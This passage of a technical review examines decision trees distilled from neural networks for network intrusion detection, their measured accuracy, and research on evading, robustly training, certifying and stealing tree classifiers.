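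*NetNN* (Razavi, Davari Fard and colleagues, 2024) runs a neural network in switches, but it needs several of them, one per layer, and a table for looking up products of 8-bit numbers. On recordings of covert channels (communication hidden in ordinary-looking traffic), the network classified over 99% of validation flows correctly, compared with 94% for a tree-based system. However, its inputs included a flow identifier. If packets from the same flow appeared in both the training and validation data, the network could have recognised individual flows instead of covert channels.

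### Mousika and its binary trees

Mousika, published in 2022, distils a more complex classifier into a hard tree for a switch. The student is a binary decision tree in which each test checks whether a single bit is 0 or 1. Each leaf can therefore become one ternary entry, with fixed values for the tested bits and "ignore" for the rest.

A tree that splits on individual bits still needs several leaves to represent an exact threshold. But the learner can use a boundary that takes fewer bit tests, such as 1,023 instead of 1,000, if testing the extra bits barely improves the classification. The tree is harder to read, because an analyst would have to work out what it means for the fifth bit of the packet length to be 1.

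The tree replaces its teacher, which in the version Mittal tested was a random forest, not a neural network. Mittal trained the tree on benign traffic and two of three botnets, then tested it on the third. Using only destination port and packet length, it flagged 21.1% of malicious packets and 57.8% of benign ones.

These numbers are suspect, because reversing every answer would have made the detector better. Four other systems, which used random forests without distillation, also flagged more than half of the benign packets and less than a third of the malicious ones. All five were trained on benign traffic from the same source, so a problem with the test seems more likely than a weakness specific to Mousika. The test is therefore weak evidence about the value of distillation.

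### The cost of one percentage point

In intrusion detection, losing a percentage point of accuracy to get a simpler model can make the model useless, though benchmark studies often treat such a loss as minor. Suppose a network carries one million benign flows and 100 malicious ones a day, and a neural detector catches 95 of the malicious flows with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It also raises 1,000 false alarms a day, so about one alarm in 12 is real.

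If a replacement tree catches the same attacks but has a false-positive rate of 1.1%, accuracy falls only from 99.9% to 98.9%. However, the tree raises 10,000 more false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 117 is then real. At one minute each, the additional alarms take 167 hours of analyst time, or about 21 eight-hour shifts.

Accuracy is even less sensitive to missed attacks. A tree that missed all 100 attacks would lose only another 0.01 points of accuracy, so a comparison between teacher and student has to give the false-positive rate and the share of attacks caught (recall) separately.

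### CyberSentinel: a forest labelled by an autoencoder

Mittal's CyberSentinel uses distillation to remove a neural network from the path of the traffic. Its teacher is Magnifier, an autoencoder from HorusEye. In HorusEye, a forest in the switch flags suspicious traffic, which Magnifier then checks on the control plane. CyberSentinel distills Magnifier into a forest so that the switch can classify traffic on its own.

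The student is an isolation forest, a collection of hard trees for finding unusual inputs. Each tree divides a sample of normal traffic at randomly chosen thresholds. An unusual input tends to be alone after only a few splits, so a short path suggests an anomaly. Distillation keeps these splits and adds a label to each leaf:

1. Send the benign training examples down every tree and record which ones reach each leaf.
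2. Draw 50 more inputs at random from the range of feature values that the leaf covers.
3. Average Magnifier's reconstruction error over both groups.
4. Label the leaf malicious if the average exceeds a threshold, and benign otherwise.

Each leaf therefore stores one yes-or-no label from the teacher. A new input reaches one leaf in every tree, and the majority label is the prediction. In the main tests, CyberSentinel flags traffic only if the original isolation forest also classifies it as anomalous. In this setup, distillation can remove some of the forest's false alarms but cannot detect attacks the forest misses.

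Mittal used a forest of up to 300 trees, too many to install on the switch one by one. The thresholds of all the trees divide the feature space into boxes, and every input within a box gets the same label. Mittal merged neighbouring boxes with the same label and installed the benign ones on the switch as a whitelist. The switch flags any input that matches no entry. These rules gave the same label as the forest on more than 99.4% of samples.

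The method becomes difficult with many features. If each feature had 20 thresholds, three features would give 21³ = 9,261 boxes before merging, and eight would give about 38 billion. Mittal ran an eight-feature version on the switch but could only simulate one with 21 features, because the switch had too little memory.

### CyberSentinel's detection scores

Mittal tested CyberSentinel by replaying traffic on a Tofino switch with a 40 Gbps link. The benign traffic came from recordings of connected devices, with four days used for training and the next two for testing. The attacks came from public recordings of botnets, scans, data theft and flooding attacks, and from HorusEye's attack recordings. The table gives the average recall over the attack types in each group.

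| Detector | Limit on false positives | Recall, ten public attack types | Recall, five HorusEye attack types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.005% | 44.2% | 70.5% |
| Magnifier, the teacher | 0.005% | 60.0% | 82.5% |
| HorusEye | 0.005% | 60.8% | 85.2% |
| CyberSentinel, 21 features, simulated | 0.005% | 61.9% | 86.4% |
| CyberSentinel, 8 features, on the switch | 0.2% | 60.8% | 85.2% |

In simulation, the student did slightly better than its teacher at the same limit on false positives. The version that fits on the switch matched HorusEye only when Mittal allowed it 40 times as many false positives. At a looser limit of 0.05% false positives, HorusEye caught 64.4% of the public attacks, and the switch version needed a limit of 1% to catch as many.

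These rates are per packet, and a full 40 Gbps link carries about five million 1,000-byte packets a second. If all were benign, a detector with a rate of 0.005% would wrongly flag 250 of them a second, and one with a rate of 0.2% would flag 10,000. Analysts would see fewer alarms than this because many packets belong to the same flow. The controller also blocks a flow only after at least two bursts, and only if a large enough share of them looks malicious.

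Distillation's contribution is clearest when CyberSentinel is compared with HorusEye's own switch forest, which has no teacher. With three features, the two systems had almost the same recall, but CyberSentinel correctly passed about 15–18% more benign traffic. The random inputs in step 2 were important for this. Performance improved greatly as Mittal increased them to 50 per leaf, but only slightly beyond that.

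On UNSW-NB15, another public dataset, the original isolation forest missed too many attacks, so Mittal stopped requiring it to agree with the leaf labels. The labels alone performed about as well as Magnifier on almost all the attacks tested. But although training needs only benign traffic, an operator would need labelled attacks to know which rule to use. Mittal's automatic tuning, which raised recall by about a point on the public attacks, needs them too, because it scores settings by how many attacks they catch.

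CyberSentinel also classifies some packets without the distilled forest. Its main features describe bursts of up to 15 packets, and until those features are ready, the switch uses an undistilled forest whose only input is the destination port. In one of their audits, Jacobs and colleagues found that a rule based on the port alone was likely a shortcut.

### CyberSentinel's speed and memory

CyberSentinel processed 39.6 Gbps on the 40 Gbps link, 66% more than the complete HorusEye system at 23.8 Gbps. Only part of this gain comes from removing the autoencoder. HorusEye's switch forest alone handled 31.0 Gbps, and it was slower than CyberSentinel because it sends every packet through the pipeline again to update its records. Mittal rewrote that step, which also cut the average delay per packet from 1,066 to 533 nanoseconds. The same change could speed up an undistilled forest.

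The program used nine pipeline stages, 9.9% of the switch's ordinary memory and 2.9% of its ternary memory, almost the same as HorusEye's forest. Mittal measured speed and memory with three features, but the detection scores in the table come from versions with 8 or 21 features, so the results do not show that a single configuration achieves both the best detection and the best speed and memory use.

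### Malware, phishing and the missing soft tree

Distilled trees seem to be used as replacement detectors only for network traffic. No published malware or phishing detector appears to use a soft or distilled tree in place of a neural network. Mohammed and Zhang's malware study used surrogate trees but kept the network. Biehler and colleagues designed their card-fraud trees to replace the teacher, but tested them on recorded payments.

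No organisation appears to have deployed a soft decision tree like Frosst and Hinton's as a security detector, or built a testbed version. The word "soft" can be misleading here, because some switch developers use it for trees that learn from soft labels, even though the branches are hard once the tree is converted to table entries.

A soft tree may be of little use as a detector. In a switch, it needs much of the arithmetic that makes neural networks impractical there. A server can easily do that arithmetic, so it can run the original network, which is more accurate. The soft tree's only advantage there would be that it is easier to read, but filters over traffic features are difficult to read.

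Hard trees do not always need a teacher either. *BACKORDERS* (Coelho and Schaeffer-Filho, 2022) reports F1 scores above 90% for detecting distributed denial-of-service attacks with random forests that need as few as 63 table entries.

### DeepWeave: keeping the network and adding rules

*DEEPWEAVE* (Saad, Bardhi and colleagues, 2026) combines a neural network with readable rules instead of replacing the network with them. The rules come from labelled traffic, not from the network's outputs, so this is not distillation.

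For each attack type, the software finds the features whose values differ most from those in benign traffic. It sets candidate thresholds at chosen quantiles of the benign values, for example at a connection rate that few benign flows exceed. It then joins promising conditions with "and" and discards rules that perform poorly on separate validation data. Saad and colleagues also removed rules by hand if they depended on identifiers or known artefacts of the recordings.

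Each condition resembles a branch of a soft tree, except that it uses a single feature and training adjusts the steepness of its sigmoid. An alarm for a SYN flood, in which an attacker opens many connections without completing them, might list a very high rate of connection requests (0.94) and repeated incomplete handshakes (0.88).

Saad and colleagues tried several ways of combining the rules with the network. The "guarded" version predicts an attack only when both support that prediction. The table shows this version's results on flows from CIC-IDS-2017, a dataset with known shortcuts. Macro F1 is the average of the per-class F1 scores, with each class weighted equally. The last column gives the number of false positives expected in one million benign flows, based on the false-positive rate.

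| Detector | Macro F1, 50 examples per attack | Macro F1, 5,000 examples | False-positive rate, 5,000 examples | False alarms per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWeave, guarded | 0.849 | 0.921 | 0.7% | 7,000 |
| Neural network alone | 0.595 | 0.789 | 1.3% | 13,000 |
| Random forest | 0.679 | 0.771 | 2.9% | 29,000 |
| Ordinary decision tree | 0.452 | 0.726 | 5.3% | 53,000 |
| Rules alone | 0.584 | 0.603 | 12.4% | 124,000 |

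Requiring agreement helps because the network and the rules often raise different false alarms. However, the comparison with 50 examples favours DeepWeave because Saad and colleagues built its rules from a larger pool of labelled traffic, an imbalance they acknowledge. They also did not test a distilled tree, so the table does not show whether distillation could have achieved a similar improvement.

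To test the explanations, Saad and colleagues neutralised the conditions or features each one named and measured how much of the original class probability remained. Neutralising DeepWeave's whole explanation, which averaged 2.4 conditions, left 0.11, while neutralising SHAP's top feature left 0.91. Neutralising only one DeepWeave condition, which makes the comparison fairer, left 0.13. Neutralising up to ten items for each method left 0.11 for DeepWeave and 0.77 for SHAP.

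Part of this difference comes from the design. The SHAP explanations described the neural network alone, which can spread its decision over many related features. The guarded version of DeepWeave cannot predict an attack unless a rule supports it, so disabling the rule's conditions is bound to lower the probability sharply. The test confirms that the listed conditions matter to the decision, but it does not show that the SHAP explanations were wrong. The network's contribution to a DeepWeave alarm also remains as opaque as before.

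These are all laboratory results. On an ordinary computer, DeepWeave took 278 microseconds to classify a flow, about 12 times as long as a boosted-tree classifier. Saad and colleagues say that classifying traffic at line rate may require parallel processing or a lighter first filter. They did not test the explanations with security analysts, so it is not known whether the rules would help analysts investigate alarms faster or more accurately.

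## Attack experiments: evasion and theft of tree classifiers

Some researchers claim that soft trees, besides being readable, are harder to fool with *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that attackers have altered, usually only slightly, to evade a classifier. If the claim held for network traffic and programs as well as for images, it would be a reason to use a soft tree as a detector even where nobody needs to read it.

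### Claims that soft trees resist attack

Ge, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Distilling Deep Neural Networks for Robust Classification with Soft Decision Trees*, trained soft trees on both the data and the predictions of a well-trained neural network, as Frosst and Hinton had done. They report that these trees resisted adversarial examples better than deep networks and ordinary decision trees. The abstract doesn't specify the dataset, the attack, any accuracy figures, or whether the attacker knew about the tree. The attacker's knowledge matters because an adversarial example made for the neural network may fail against the tree even if the tree has equally serious weaknesses of its own.

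*Defending Against Adversarial Examples via Soft Decision Trees Embedding* (2019) puts a soft tree inside a neural network. One network extracts features from an image, the soft tree selects the most important ones, and a smaller network uses these to classify the image. The selection is meant to remove small disturbances. The abstract reports an effective defence against state-of-the-art attacks but doesn't name the attacks or give numbers. It also doesn't describe the tree as distilled, and a network makes the final decision.

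In *Trustworthy Tree-based Machine Learning by MoS2 Flash-based Analog CAM*, Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025) built memory chips whose cells switch gradually, so each cell can act as the sigmoid of a soft tree. Each node tests a single feature. Training starts from the thresholds of a hard tree and adjusts them by gradient descent, so the soft trees imitate a hard tree's structure, not a neural network.

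On MNIST, at a depth of 20, the soft tree was 91.3% accurate and the hard tree 88.3%. Wen and colleagues then replaced the single pixel tested at the root with random noise. The soft tree's accuracy fell by 1.7% and the hard tree's by 14.3%. If a hard tree sends an input down the wrong branch at the root, later nodes can't correct the error. In a soft tree, the root contributes only one factor to each path probability, and the other nodes can outweigh it.

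Wen and colleagues call this an adversarial attack, but the noise is random rather than chosen by an attacker to cause errors. If the root's threshold lies halfway between black and white, a random value stays on the correct side about half the time. An attacker who knew the tree could choose a value on the wrong side every time, and could also alter the pixels that other nodes test. The experiment shows that the soft tree tolerates noise. The soft tree also tolerated errors that Wen and colleagues simulated in the chip's stored thresholds, which lowered its accuracy by 0.6% and the hard tree's by 45.3%.

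### How a model can hide its weaknesses from an attack

Many attacks on neural networks rely on the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each feature. If the gradient is close to zero, such an attack may fail even though a small change would cause a misclassification. Researchers call this *gradient masking*, and soft trees are prone to it.

The probability p that a node sends an input to the right changes with the weighted sum at the rate βp(1 − p). When the weighted sum, including the bias, is 1, this rate is 0.197 for β = 1 and 0.00045 for β = 10, more than 400 times smaller. At β = 20, a computer using 32-bit floating-point numbers rounds p to exactly 1, so the rate it calculates is exactly zero. The node's boundary, where p = 0.5, stays where the weighted sum is zero, whatever the value of β.

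The distance from an input x to that boundary is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. If the weights are 3 and 4 and the weighted sum is 1, the distance is 1/√(3² + 4²) = 0.2. Multiplying the weights and bias by ten gives 10/50, which is again 0.2. A tree with a larger β can therefore defeat a gradient-based attack without being any harder to fool.

Weighted sums can also make a node's decision easier to change. If every weight in a filter over 784 pixels is +0.1 or −0.1, changing each pixel by 0.013, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), can shift the weighted sum by 1. A person would hardly see the change. A hard tree's test depends on one pixel, so changes to other pixels don't affect it, but a tiny change to that pixel can flip the result if its value is close to the threshold.

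To change a hard tree's prediction, an attacker must move the input at least as far as the nearest boundary on its path. The attacker may have to move it farther, because the leaves across that boundary may predict the same class. This minimum doesn't apply to a soft tree, where small shifts at several nodes can together make a different leaf the most probable one.

Hard trees mask gradients completely, because their output is constant within each leaf. Chen, Zhang and colleagues warn in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) that this can make the trees seem safer than they are. They attacked ordinary decision trees with a simple greedy search and with an exact method that finds the smallest possible change. On a diabetes dataset with features scaled from 0 to 1, the largest change to any feature averaged 0.206 with the greedy search and 0.060 with the exact method.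 The greedy search therefore overestimated the tree's robustness more than threefold.

### The rise and fall of defensive distillation

Distillation once looked like a defence. In defensive distillation, a network learns from another network's soft targets at a high temperature and then classifies at a temperature of 1. In early tests, this reduced sensitivity to gradient-based attacks. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) still described the method's effect on the robustness of neural networks as strong and positive.

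Carlini and Wagner then designed stronger attacks that distillation didn't stop (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026, *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*). The change of temperature helps explain distillation's earlier success. If a student trained at a temperature of 20 gives two classes probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, its logits differ by about 40. At a temperature of 1, the same difference gives the less likely class a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the gradient almost disappears. Lowering the temperature, like raising β, makes the boundary between the classes harder to find but doesn't move it, because it still lies where the two logits are equal.

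Given this history, a failed gradient-based attack is weak evidence for Ge and colleagues' claim. The history doesn't refute the claim, because their student is a tree and they may not have used a high temperature. A convincing test would use an adaptive attack that doesn't depend on large gradients, and would measure its success against the tree itself. No published study appears to have run such a test on a soft tree distilled from a security classifier.

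Distillation may still help if the teacher is already robust. Takahashi and colleagues cite research suggesting that robustness comes from adversarial training and that distillation passes it on to the student. In adversarial training, a model trains on altered inputs with their correct labels. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, students learned from a robust teacher and also trained on altered images. One student classified 84.0% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 60.9% under a simple one-step attack and to 51.9% under AutoAttack, a stronger standard test.

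Small students kept less of the teacher's robustness. With an older version of the method, a student with 21 million parameters reached 53.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, and one with 1 million reached 44.3%. Both students were neural networks, so a tree's accuracy can't be predicted from these figures. But Frosst and Hinton's MNIST tree has only about 200,000 parameters, so it would be unwise to assume that a tree of that size would inherit most of a teacher's robustness.

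### The smallest change that fools a tree

For one hard tree with single-feature tests, it is easy to find the smallest change to an input that alters the predicted class. Each leaf covers a box in the feature space, so one can calculate the distance from the input to every box that predicts another class and pick the nearest. With 256 leaves, this takes a fraction of a second.

Finding an evasion is harder for an ensemble of trees, because one change affects the votes of many trees. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even finding any input that an ensemble assigns to a chosen class is NP-complete. In practice, a solver for mixed-integer programs (optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers) could find the smallest evading changes for the ensembles they tested. Each variable records whether an input passes a test or reaches a leaf, and the constraints keep these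 values consistent with each other.

They used this method to compare classifiers that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. The boosted trees, random forest and neural network were all highly accurate, with test errors of 0.20% to 0.25%. Kantchelian and colleagues then took 100 images that every model classified correctly and measured how much each image had to change before the model got it wrong. They measured change in four ways:

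- the number of pixels altered,
- the total change across all pixels,
- the straight-line distance between the two images,
- the largest change to any one pixel.

Boosted trees and random forests ranked last on all four measures.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the trees. The solver finds the smallest change that fools a tree ensemble, but Kantchelian and colleagues had to use an approximate search for the neural network. That search may have missed smaller changes, making the network look more robust than it is. However, another model, built from groups of linear classifiers, did about as well as the network even though the solver could find the smallest change for it too. The trees' low ranking is therefore probably real, at least for this task.

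The result has little bearing on Ge and colleagues' trees, because the method covers only tests on single features. The method does not cover Frosst and Hinton's filters. A soft tree converted to a hard one would be easier to analyse. Each of its leaves covers a region with flat sides, so solving a separate small optimisation problem for each leaf would give the exact smallest change.

Kantchelian and colleagues also tried to strengthen the boosted trees. In each of 1,000 training rounds, they added altered versions of all 11,876 training images, with up to 28 pixels changed and the correct labels kept. The new model had a test error of 0.20%, slightly lower than before, and attackers had to alter more pixels to fool it than to fool any other model in the comparison. On the other three measures, which the training did not target, it became easier to fool than the original trees.

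### Growing trees that resist small changes

Chen and colleagues make trees more resistant to evasion by changing how splits are chosen. An ordinary tree learner treats feature values as fixed when it scores a split. Their method assumes that an attacker can move each value up or down by up to ε, so an example within ε of the threshold could end up on either side. It scores each split by the worst outcome the attacker could cause and picks the split with the best score.

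An example with ten points illustrates this. One split classifies 80% of them correctly, but every point lies so close to the threshold that an attacker could make all ten answers wrong. Another split classifies only 70% correctly, but no change within the attacker's limit can lower that figure. CART would select the first split because it has the higher score, while the robust method selects the second.

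The table shows the average change needed to fool ordinary and robust models. All features run from 0 to 1, and the size of a change is the largest change to any one feature.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy, ordinary → robust | Change needed, ordinary → robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | One tree | 94.2% → 94.8% | 0.173 → 0.463 |
| Diabetes | One tree | 74.7% → 68.8% | 0.060 → 0.203 |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 1,000 trees | 99.8% → 99.7% | 0.064 → 0.315 |
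| MNIST, all digits | 200 trees | 98.0% → 98.0% | 0.072 → 0.373 |
| Web spam | 100 trees | 99.2% → 98.3% | 0.024 → 0.049 |

The first three rows give exact minimum changes. For the last two, Chen and colleagues had to use a search that may not find the smallest change, so those models could be easier to fool than they appear.

Web spam, the dataset closest to security, shows the smallest benefit. The change needed to evade the classifier doubled, but the error rate also rose from 0.8% to 1.7%. For a filter that handles millions of pages a day, the extra errors on ordinary pages could outweigh the added resistance.

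Calculating the worst case for every possible split would take too long, so for boosted trees Chen and colleagues check only four cases, in which the attacker leaves all the uncertain examples in place, moves them all left, moves them all right, or swaps the two sides. In *TREANT*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) object that a real attacker isn't limited to these four choices. They add that an attacker sees the finished tree, while a greedy learner defends each split without knowing which splits will come below it, so a change that looks harmless at one node may become useful to the attacker once the tree has more levels.

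The TREANT method places each uncertain example on the side of the split where it would do more damage. It then restricts the leaves below so that later splits can't give the attacker a better option than the one already accounted for.

TREANT also gives the attacker a budget and a list of permitted changes, each with a cost, instead of allowing the same change to every feature. In census records, for example, a divorced person can claim never to have married at a cost of 1, lower their stated education by one level for 20, or add up to four working hours a week for 100. The largest budget tested was 120.

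Calzavara and colleagues tried every relevant attack within the attacker's budget. On wine-quality data, ordinary ensembles did little better than guessing once the attacker had half the maximum budget. The next table gives the AUC of three robust methods trained and tested against an attacker with the full budget.

| Dataset | Training on altered examples | Chen and colleagues' method | TREANT |
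|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |
| Wine quality | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.801 |
| Credit default | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

TREANT did best on all three datasets, but the comparison uses the kind of attacker TREANT was designed to resist. Chen and colleagues designed their method for equal changes in both directions, but many of the changes permitted here go only one way. None of the datasets comes from malware or network traffic.

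Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, tested eight methods on six datasets and timed them. Two of the datasets are closer to security. One concerns online payment fraud, and the other, from Microsoft, is for predicting which computers will become infected with malware, not for recognising malicious files. Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly however the attacker changes them within the limit.

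| Method | Malware, no attack | Malware, attack | Fraud, no attack | Fraud, attack | Training time, fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 58% | 41% | 77% | 10% | 0.3 s |
| Chen and colleagues' method, forest | 60% | 57% | 76% | 73% | 2.2 s |
| Chen and colleagues' method, boosted trees | 59% | 46% | 74% | 41% | 3.1 s |
| GROOT forest | 59% | 58% | 77% | 76% | 2.5 s |
| Robust Boost | 60% | 60% | 78% | 78% | 2,823 s |

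GROOT is a faster way to choose robust splits, and Robust Boost is a slower method for boosted trees. On the fraud data, GROOT made a forest far more robust without lowering its accuracy and added about two seconds to training. TREANT didn't finish on the three largest datasets within the 48 hours allowed for training, tuning and verification. On a dataset of 351 examples, TREANT took 2,905 seconds to train, compared with half a second for GROOT.

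These results need some caution because, as Gerlach and colleagues note, a model can become robust simply by predicting the most common class nearly all the time. A model that always gave the same answer would have identical accuracy with and without an attack. Robust Boost shows this pattern in the table, and accuracy alone can't rule out this explanation. For fraud, one would also want to know how many fraudulent payments each model still caught.

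The fraud results also depend heavily on tuning. Gerlach and colleagues chose the size of the permitted changes so that an ordinary forest would lose about 10% of its correct answers, but the ordinary forest in the table lost 87%.

### Certifying a finished tree

A failed attack does not prove that a classifier is robust, since the attack may have been too weak. *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese, 2020) presents TreeCert, which produces certificates for hard trees, or proofs that no attack within stated limits can succeed. TreeCert translates the tree into if-then statements, adds a program that describes everything the attacker may do, and analyses the two together.

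In one of the paper's examples, a tree classifies an input with the values 6 and 8. The attacker has a budget of 10 and can lower the first value by up to 1 at a cost of 5, or raise the second by up to 1 at a cost of 4. The budget allows either action twice, which could bring the first value down to 4 or the second up to 10. The tree changes its answer when the first value reaches 5, so TreeCert can't certify this input.

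TreeCert works with ranges and relationships between values instead of trying every possible attack, which makes it fast but can raise false alarms. An analysis that kept only the two ranges above would also consider the combination of 4 and 10, even though its cost of 18 exceeds the attacker's limit. Such an analysis may wrongly report that an input is vulnerable, but it never certifies an input that the described attacker could change successfully. On trees small enough for an exact check, TreeCert's estimate of the error rate under attack was at most 0.02 too high.

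The guarantee covers only the changes listed in the description of the attacker, so it doesn't cover any other easy change a malware author finds. It also applies only to the inputs tested.

Gerlach and colleagues found that exact verification of the two fast robust forests took 10 to 100 times as long as training them, and that verification time grew steeply with the depth and number of trees. A single distilled tree avoids this steep growth, which gives it an advantage over a forest when someone needs proof of robustness.

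### Could distillation and robust training work together?

TreeCert works without changes on hard trees distilled from neural networks, because it takes a finished tree as input and these trees have the same form as any other hard tree.

Robust training should, in principle, also be compatible with distillation. Chen and colleagues' method for boosted trees grows regression trees and can use any standard loss. Li and colleagues' rectified trees, which learn from soft labels, are equivalent to regression trees fitted by squared error. One could therefore give each training example the teacher's soft target, keep that target when the attacker changes the example, and choose splits by their worst-case error. None of the robust-training studies above tested this with a neural teacher.

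Combining distillation with robust training makes sense only for a tree that will replace the network. Suppose a network calls a connection malicious when it sends 4,000 bytes and benign when it sends 4,100. A good surrogate should reproduce this behaviour, so that an analyst can see how easily an attacker could exploit it. Robust training discourages such behaviour, so it would lower the surrogate's fidelity where the network is weakest and make the network look safer than it is.

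The training inputs also matter, because a robust teacher's answers on ordinary examples don't show the student how the teacher responds to altered ones. The student would also need altered inputs, with either the original labels or the teacher's answers. Generating inputs at random, as Bastani and colleagues do, might miss the rare changes an attacker would look for.

### Why malware and traffic differ from images

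Kantchelian and colleagues chose images of digits partly because each pixel can change independently of the others. This is rarely true of security features. For example, adding packets to a connection also changes its total bytes, its average packet size and usually its duration. An attack that alters feature values directly may therefore produce a combination that no real connection could have.

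The altered input also has to keep working. Raising the brightness of every pixel by 1% leaves a picture recognisable, but adding 1 to every byte of a program would almost certainly break it. But a malware author doesn't need to keep the change small, because a program can carry megabytes of useless data and still do its damage. An equally large change would ruin a picture. A single limit on the size of the change, such as ε, can therefore be too loose for one feature and far too strict for another.

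Some evasions also burden the attacker more than others. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when a device sends more than 50 requests per second and its packets average less than 100 bytes. A botnet sending 1,000 small requests per second can avoid the alarm by slowing down to 50, which sacrifices 95% of its speed. It can also pad its packets, which uses more bandwidth but keeps the speed. The attacker will usually choose the less burdensome change, so adding the packet-size test makes the detector easier to evade than one that tests speed alone, although it may prevent false alarms.

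When Jacobs and colleagues tested Kitsune, they slowed the attack, which would make it take longer for a real attacker. Altering bytes in recorded VPN sessions shows what a neural network relies on, but not what an attacker could do on a live connection.

Some of the methods above can represent these differences. Kantchelian and colleagues allow a separate cost for each feature and constraints between features, such as a rule that exactly one of several options must be true. TREANT and TreeCert can limit changes to one direction, or to features that start within a certain range. Writing realistic rules still takes expert knowledge of the attacks.

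Tests in the feature space are still useful because they give a lower limit on a detector's robustness. If no combination of permitted feature values fools the detector, no working program or connection with those values can fool it. The reverse isn't true, because a combination that fools the detector may be impossible to produce in a working program or connection.

### Stealing a tree

An outsider who distils a copy of a detector by querying it can experiment on the copy without alerting the owner. Such copies are usually approximate, but two recent attacks recovered the structure of hard trees much more completely.

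*BarkBeetle* (Wang, Sander and colleagues, 2025) attacked decision trees by causing faults in the device that runs them. The attack recovered the trees' features and thresholds, even when a path tested the same feature more than once. Earlier attacks that used only a model's outputs often missed such repetitions, and some needed confidence scores as well as class labels. On trees trained with public datasets, BarkBeetle also used far fewer queries than an earlier attack.

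Wang and colleagues showed that the attack works on real hardware, a small Raspberry Pi microcontroller board. The target was a diabetes classifier with 11 leaves and a depth of 5. The attack needed about 1,900 extra queries because many of the faults had to be repeated. It requires physical access to the device, which is plausible for a sensor in a public place but less so for a switch in a locked server room.

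Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026), in *TrEEStealer*, attacked decision trees in trusted execution environments. These are protected areas of a processor that should keep a program secret even from the company whose computer runs it. The processor still leaked information about which branches the tree took. This was enough to reconstruct whole trees, including every feature, every threshold and the order of the nodes, even when the service returned only a class or a number. Sander and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Intel SGX and AMD SEV, and found vulnerable code in the widely used libraries OpenCV, mlpack and emlearn.

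This attacker needs control of the operating system or of the software that manages virtual machines. A remote malware author wouldn't normally have that, but a dishonest cloud provider or an intruder in its systems might. Sander and colleagues warn that a stolen tree can help people evade the classifier and can reveal private information about its training data.

Neither attack targeted a distilled tree or a security detector, but once trained, a distilled hard tree runs like any other hard tree, so the same risks apply. A soft tree that computes every filter for every input wouldn't reveal a single path the way a hard tree does, which might make it harder to steal through leaked branch decisions. However, its output probabilities could give an attacker more information than a class label would. Neither study tested either possibility.

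### Who gains more from readable rules?

A detector's operators can use a readable tree to find shortcuts, correct bad thresholds and prove that certain changes won't fool it. An attacker who obtains the tree can see which features matter and how much each must change to evade detection.

How much an attacker gains from a tree's rules depends on whether the tree makes the decisions. The rules of a replacement tree always determine the classifier's decisions. A surrogate's rules only approximate those of another model, so they can point to a real weakness, as Kitsune's did, or mislead the attacker, as those for the VPN detector would have.

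How much an attacker gains from reading the tree also depends on what its rules test. If a rule identifies an attack by its port number, an attacker who reads it can change the port. Knowing the rule helps much less if it tests for behaviour that the attack can't do without. The defender can also read the tree to find and remove easily evaded tests before an attacker uses them, which isn't possible with an opaque network.

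Keeping the tree secret can slow attackers down, but it's a poor substitute for removing those tests, because BarkBeetle and TrEEStealer show that some attackers can recover a hard tree's thresholds. Using a neural network doesn't avoid the problem, since an outsider can distil it into a readable tree and study that. The defender usually has better training data and unlimited access to the model, so readable rules probably favour the defender if someone checks them and fixes the problems they find, but otherwise the rules may benefit only the attacker.
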